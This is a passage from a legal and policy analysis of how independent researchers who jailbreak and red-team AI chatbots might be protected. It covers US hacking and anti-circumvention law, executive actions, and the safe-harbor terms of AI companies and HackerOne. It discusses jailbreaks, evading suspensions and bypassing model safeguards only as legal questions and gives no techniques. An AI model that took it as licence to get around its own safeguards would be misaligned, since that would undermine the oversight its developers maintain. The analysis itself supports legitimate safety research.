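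5. Officials decide at least once a year whether the company can stay in the program.

The memorandum requires the program to comply with the CFAA and does not claim that the president can waive the act. It treats the companies' operations as a lawful part of federal agents' own investigations, protective work and intelligence gathering. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) similarly presents it as a new tool for law enforcement.

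This wording matters because, under subsection (f), the CFAA does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement agency. The government appears to argue that each operation is the agency's own activity because the agency approves and controls it, even if a company's employees carry it out.

If judges accept that argument, participants will have much better protection than the Justice Department's charging policy gives researchers. The exception removes the violation itself, so a prosecutor has nothing to charge and a victim has no claim under the CFAA. A later president could end the program but could not retroactively make a lawful operation a crime. The protection would come from the exception Congress wrote, and the president would bring the companies within it.

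The weak point of the CFAA exception is that a company's work may not count as the activity "of a law enforcement agency". Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) describes this as unclear and warns that a company might have to defend a private lawsuit to find out. The corresponding exception in Section 1201 expressly includes people working under a government contract, but the CFAA's does not. A plaintiff would argue that Congress knew how to protect contractors and chose not to in the CFAA.

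The government could reply that agencies have always used informants and hired experts, so an exception limited to their own employees would make little sense. That seems the better argument when a company does exactly what the written approval says, but it is much weaker once the company exceeds the approval. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a case about text messages in a Navy recruiting campaign, the Supreme Court held that a contractor cannot share the government's immunity if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

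Most countries make it a crime to break into a computer, wherever the intruder is, and Cooley points out that a contract with the US government gives no immunity from foreign law. A company could follow all of the government's instructions and still face charges in the country where the server is located. An innocent hosting company whose server went down in the same operation might also sue in an American court, though a criminal group is unlikely to.

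A later administration could also read subsection (f) more narrowly before the five-year limit expired. A company that had stayed within its written approval would then have a strong defense of entrapment by estoppel, because an official with authority had known the plan and told the company to go ahead.

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) also says that the government still has to work out key points. The program's operating procedures were due by October 11.

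Independent researchers could not use this program, which targets only foreign criminal groups. It would also be a poor model for AI research. The companies' legal argument gets stronger as the government takes more control, but independent testing is valuable largely because neither the developer nor the government decides what to look for.

A limited version might still work. Suppose the Justice Department were investigating whether a hiring chatbot discriminated against applicants, and it hired a professor to test the chatbot. The professor could argue that the tests were part of a lawful investigation and so fell within subsection (f). But the department would choose the questions and might keep the answers confidential. The professor would also be acting for the government, so the constitutional limits on searches would apply.

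### What an order protecting AI research could add

A president could order the attorney general to extend the charging policy beyond security flaws to "harmful or discriminatory outputs", a phrase from Executive Order 14110, and to apply it to Section 1201 and the fraud laws as well. This would close the policy's main gap for the researcher in the running case, but the expanded policy would be as easy to withdraw as the current one.

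Trump's treatment of TikTok suggests a stronger form of protection than a general non-enforcement policy. In January 2025 he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce, for 75 days, a law that penalized companies for distributing the app. He also ordered the attorney general to tell those companies in writing that they had not broken the law. In later letters to Apple, Google and others, the department said it was irrevocably giving up its claims. A later attorney general would find it harder to go back on similar letters to named researchers than on a general policy.

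However, legal scholars doubt that a president can suspend an act of Congress as in the TikTok case, so a court might not honor the letters. Similar letters would also protect researchers less, because only the attorney general can enforce the TikTok law, while a developer can sue under the CFAA or Section 1201 regardless of what the Justice Department has promised.

Federal law lets the Justice Department tell any court what it thinks is in the interests of the United States. An executive order could direct the department to file a brief supporting any good-faith tester sued by a company. The brief could argue, for instance, that a jailbreak prompt is not unauthorized access. Judges would not have to agree, but they would give the brief some weight, and a developer might be less willing to sue if it expected the government to oppose the suit.

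Purchasing is probably the president's best tool because it can change what developers do. An order could require companies that sell AI to federal agencies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Trump already used this tool in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to include terms on political neutrality in their contracts for language models.

Contract conditions need a legal basis too. A 1949 law lets the president set federal purchasing policy to make purchasing more economical and efficient. Several courts blocked President Biden's vaccination requirement for contractors' employees, but courts disagreed about how far the president's power under that law goes. A condition that lets outsiders find faults in the product is more closely related to what the government is buying, so it should be easier to defend.

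The drafters would also have to decide who could enforce the promise. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let clinics and hospitals sue drug makers over price limits in the makers' agreements with the government. A court might bar a researcher's suit for the same reason if the promise appeared only in a federal contract. The order could avoid this by requiring the developer to put the promise in its public terms of use, so that the researcher could rely on it directly. A later president could drop the condition from new contracts, but existing ones would normally keep it until they expired or the parties changed them.

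With all these measures in force, the five acts in the running case would look like this:

| Act | What the order could do | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Jailbreak prompts | Make federal charges very unlikely | Suits and suspensions by developers that had made no promise |
| (b) Second account | Tell prosecutors to decline if the work was in good faith | A CFAA suit, and charges under state hacking laws |
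| (c) Rate limit | The same, if the tests did not disrupt the service | A contract claim, or a CFAA suit over damage |
| (d) Encryption | Tell prosecutors not to bring Section 1201 charges | A suit by any injured party that had made no promise |
| (e) Publication | The same for any code that breaks the encryption | A suit over distributing a circumvention tool |

The order would add the least protection for act (d), because federal charges against a researcher with no profit motive are already unlikely. The realistic threat is a private suit, and parties other than the developer may also be able to sue.

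A pardon is the only federal protection a president can grant that a successor cannot revoke. It can cover a whole class of people before anyone has charged them. In 1977, President Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders, including many who had never been charged. An outgoing president could do the same for good-faith AI testers, which would protect them from federal prosecution for earlier work even if the next administration revoked an executive order protecting them. But a pardon cannot cover future offenses or stop a private suit, and a researcher planning a test could not know whether a pardon would follow.

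## Permission granted by AI companies

A developer can give a researcher permission to use its computers, which a prosecutor or a president cannot do. If the developer authorizes a test in advance, it has no claim for unauthorized access under the CFAA, and a prosecutor would struggle to bring a charge.

A developer's permission also helps researchers outside the CFAA, in ways the Justice Department's charging policy does not. Under Section 1201, a developer can consent to a researcher breaking digital locks on software the developer owns. It can also waive its terms of use and leave the researcher's account open.

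A company's promise protects researchers more if it says their work is authorized than if it says only that the company won't take legal action. GitHub, a software platform, has a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of flaws. It tells people who follow the program's rules that it considers their research "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA, which removes an element of the crime, lack of authorization. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises only that the company will not take legal action. A researcher facing a prosecutor would still have to make the argument, which is a good one, that a company that invites people to look for flaws has also authorized them to look.

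### The 2024 study and the open letter

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors, mainly for conventional security research, and Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere had no safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks as long as the tester immediately reported any prohibited output. The review found no safe harbor at Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

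The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge how careful the work was or why the companies acted. The exception is the artist Reid Southen, whose bans from Midjourney also came up in the 2024 copyright rulemaking. The bans extended to credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to replace a lost account.

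The evidence that researchers have held back comes from informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Others tested milder prompts than they thought the subject called for, or showed their findings only to close contacts. People with friends at a company also seemed to get into its researcher access program more easily. These conversations don't show how much research the companies deterred, but the fear of losing an account is reasonable, because several unrelated projects may depend on it.

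Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises, because a company that has agreed not to sue can still close a researcher's account. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would treat good-faith research as authorized, waive conflicting terms and bring no claims under the CFAA or Section 1201. The researcher would have to follow the company's disclosure rules, and the company could not be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake.

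"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests two ways to run the technical safe harbor. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, issue them access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance and, if the company suspended them anyway, appeal to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

The open letter of March 2024 asked companies for both promises, and a 2025 brief published by Stanford HAI repeated the case for them. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the study by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", but left the scope unclear. The group got no reply when it emailed OpenAI to ask how the company's usage policy applied to research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) took the argument to policymakers, pointing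 out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group led by Longpre, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover every kind of AI flaw and include a safe harbor, and a shared center that would pass each report to all the companies affected. Sharing reports would be useful because a prompt that defeats one model often defeats others. Even with such a center, though, a researcher who tries the same jailbreak on five companies' chatbots would still need permission from all five.

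### The promises made to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A company could comply by offering bounties or prizes for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behavior, or by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty. The second option was easy because the bounty could still be limited to ordinary security flaws. The commitment covered rewards and reporting, so a company could keep it and still sue or ban researchers.

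The companies kept this voluntary commitment unevenly. Inflection had no bug bounty when Longpre and colleagues reviewed it more than seven months after the commitment was made. Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024 and linked it to the commitments, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an email address where anyone can report a jailbreak.

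OpenAI started a bounty in April 2023, but its rules excluded the content of a model's answers unless there was also a security problem. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems. This program accepts reports of attacks that hijack someone else's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time, and of some other risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are still out of scope.

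The rest of the industry has done less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Where policies mentioned them, companies accepted reports about access to other people's data in all nine cases but reports about jailbreaks in only three of 11. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some kind of safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the others.

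### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that a company can adopt for its own reporting program. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance before drafting the wording.

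HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits a company that adopts it to do the following for good-faith research on its AI systems:

- treat the research as authorized
- waive any terms of use that would interfere with it
- take no legal action and make no report against the researcher, even for bypassing technological protections
- help to show that the work was in good faith if someone else sues and the researcher asks for help

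The definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability, so a study of biased answers should qualify. It also omits the word "solely", so a second motive, such as publishing a paper, is less of a problem. A developer could still argue that an outcome was intended, for example if a researcher objected to a filter that refuses political questions by design.

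Researchers must design the work to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer. Taking sensitive data, copying the system to build a competitor or demanding payment before revealing a flaw may put the work outside the definition. Researchers must also report their work to the company while its program is active. Someone who tests a chatbot in March and plans to report in June could lose the protection if the program closes in May.

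The statement is mainly a legal safe harbor. It waives the terms that a researcher might break, but it includes no promise to keep an account open and no right of appeal. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that adopting the statement does not widen a program's scope. A company could therefore display the badge on its profile while excluding its main chatbot from the systems that people may test.

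No leading AI developer appears to have adopted the statement. Anthropic runs its public bug bounty through HackerOne, but the AI safe harbor field was blank in the program's record of May 7, 2026. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, for security research, by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The AI version will therefore probably spread more slowly unless large customers or regulators ask for it.

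### What the current terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The changelog doesn't list either ban among the November changes, so both are probably older. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners, possibly with written terms. The policies also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that permission appears in a section about training competing models and may only clarify that section. A researcher who sends a model the same job application under different names could call it benchmarking, while OpenAI could call it safety testing, and the policies don't settle which it is.

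These bans are hard to reconcile with the safe harbor for academic safety research that OpenAI added in 2024. In June 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page still welcomed good-faith hackers, but it contained no safe harbor and referred them to its bug bounty rules.

Anthropic's disclosure policy covers technical flaws in its websites and applications. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with the models' answers. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but that is weaker than permission to look for them. The policy also requires researchers to obey every applicable law. If a judge decided that a test violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Anthropic could argue that the researcher had broken this condition and lost the policy's protection. The Librarian of Congress removed a similar condition from the copyright exemption for security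 research in 2021.

Piao and colleagues report that Google does not accept jailbreaks as security flaws, because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully, but has a separate channel for reports about abuse of its products. Meta excludes problems that people cannot reproduce consistently. These rules determine which reports a company will accept or reward, and a company can refuse to pay for a report without objecting to the test. Researchers still need permission to test, and in 2024 both companies' terms prohibited bypassing a model's safety restrictions.

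For the study of bias in the running case, each act stands as follows:

| Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | A company with HackerOne's AI safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Jailbreak prompts | Prohibited without approval | Outside the safe harbor | Permitted |
| (b) Second account | Not permitted for a bias study | Outside the safe harbor | Unclear |
| (c) Rate limit | Not permitted for a bias study | Outside the safe harbor | Probably permitted if it disrupts nothing |
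| (d) Encryption | No clear permission | Security flaws only | Permitted |
| (e) Publication | No general permission | Security flaws only, with agreed timing | Depends on the program's rules |

The last column assumes that the program's scope includes the chatbot and its application.

OpenAI's safety bounty rewards people who find a way to evade a suspension or the company's controls on automated use. A suspended researcher might therefore be rewarded for opening a second account to show that the suspension system fails and reporting it, but opening one to finish a study of bias would still break the rules.

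OpenAI's November terms create a new difficulty for act (e) because they prohibit supplying its models' outputs to train a rival model, even if the outputs came from an evaluation. A researcher who publishes 10,000 transcripts so that others can check the results is not supplying them for training, but somebody else may use them for that. Stating clearly why the transcripts were published and restricting their reuse would help.

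Researchers can also apply to work with a company. OpenAI commissions tests from a network of red teamers it has selected, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. It also pays for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, but applicants must submit their names and experience for approval and sign a non-disclosure agreement. People in these programs have the clearest permission available, but the company chooses who takes part and may control what they publish.

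### Why companies are cautious

Companies' best reason for caution is that they cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, since both may send the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would not help criminals, because anyone who hid their findings or harmed people would lose its protection. If researchers registered their projects in advance, the company could also compare each account's activity with the registered project.

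That reply works for most subjects, but not for the most dangerous ones. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, the harm may be done before anyone reviews the person's motives, so vetting applicants for such tests makes sense. It makes much less sense for a study of biased answers. A company could easily give everyone permission to test for bias while still requiring approval for tests involving weapons.

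Another objection is that many AI flaws cannot be fixed like ordinary bugs. OpenAI wrote in the rules for its first bounty that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget reported. This is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, since a company could receive thousands of reports about the same weakness, but a poor reason to threaten the people who send them. Promising not to sue also costs far less than running a bounty.

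Companies also worry about competitors who use a model's answers to train their own. HackerOne's wording therefore excludes work done to copy a system. Longpre and colleagues accept that the risks of a safe harbor need more study, and nobody seems to have measured whether existing ones have increased misuse. Companies may also withhold permission to avoid embarrassing headlines from independent tests, but that would be hard to prove in any particular case.

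### How quickly permission can disappear

A company can usually change its terms whenever it likes. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on October 21, 2026, and they took effect 30 days later. Anthropic reserves the right to change its disclosure policy at any time by publishing a new version.

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic moved its reporting program to a new page on HackerOne, posting the new program's terms and closing the old program within 20 minutes. The old program was listed with HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research, but the safe harbor field in the new program's record was blank (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's own promise not to sue carried over unchanged, so researchers may have lost little protection in practice, but someone halfway through a test could easily have missed the change.

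Frequent changes are not always bad for researchers. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. Changes to what a program accepted were about twice as common as changes to what it excluded.

Anthropic partly protects past work by continuing to apply the old policy to flaws reported before a policy change. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on March 1, Anthropic narrows the policy on March 10, and the researcher reports the flaw on March 15. The old policy would not clearly apply, even though the researcher did the work under it. HackerOne does better on this point in its guidance, where it tells companies that they may not remove a safe harbor retroactively. But that instruction is not in the statement that companies adopt.

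If a company changes its policy, authorization it gave earlier should protect a researcher better than a promise not to sue. Liability under the CFAA depends on whether the researcher had permission at the time of access, so withdrawing permission in April should not make a test done in March illegal. In this respect, clear permission from a company protects past work better than the Justice Department's policy, because earlier tests are open to prosecution if the department withdraws that policy.

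### Other people's systems and data

A company can give permission only for what it controls. Suppose a hospital builds an appointment chatbot on OpenAI's model. OpenAI could authorize tests of the model, but the researcher would also need the hospital's permission, because the chatbot runs partly on the hospital's servers and may reveal patients' records. Neither organization could waive the patients' legal claims. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook users had agreed to the access but Facebook had not, and the users' permission was not enough.

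Anthropic's permission for testing doesn't cover systems run by its suppliers, even those at an Anthropic web address. OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test connections between its agents and outside services to obey those services' terms. Staying within these limits will get harder as agents do more of their work on other companies' websites, because one test may then involve a dozen systems with different rules.

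### Whether a researcher could enforce a promise

A researcher who is sued can argue that the company's promise authorized the access, or that it was an offer they accepted by following the rules. They can also rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can hold a company to a promise when someone has reasonably relied on it. No court appears to have ruled on a safe harbor for AI research, but a developer would have a weak case if it sued someone for doing what its website invited them to do.

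Vague promises are much less reliable. In 2017 the drone maker DJI announced a bug bounty before it had published full terms. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, reported that the company had exposed private keys and customer data, and DJI offered him $30,000. They then argued over the conditions, and DJI brought up the CFAA in a letter to him. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account of the dispute.

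Anthropic's promise has full terms, but it applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. Contract law in California and many other states requires a party to use such discretion honestly, so Anthropic probably could not call a careful researcher dishonest just because the findings were embarrassing. Proving that it had done so would still require a lawsuit. HackerOne advises companies not to decide on their own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and to look to accepted research practices if they disagree with the researcher, but its standard statement does not include this advice.

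Getting an account back would be harder than defending a lawsuit. OpenAI offers an appeal but reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes that is necessary to protect its service or other people. A judge would be reluctant to order a company to keep serving a customer it considers dangerous, and the financial loss from a closed account is usually too small to justify suing. A researcher who needs continued access should ask for written permission that specifies the project, accounts and dates, and requires the company to give notice before any suspension.
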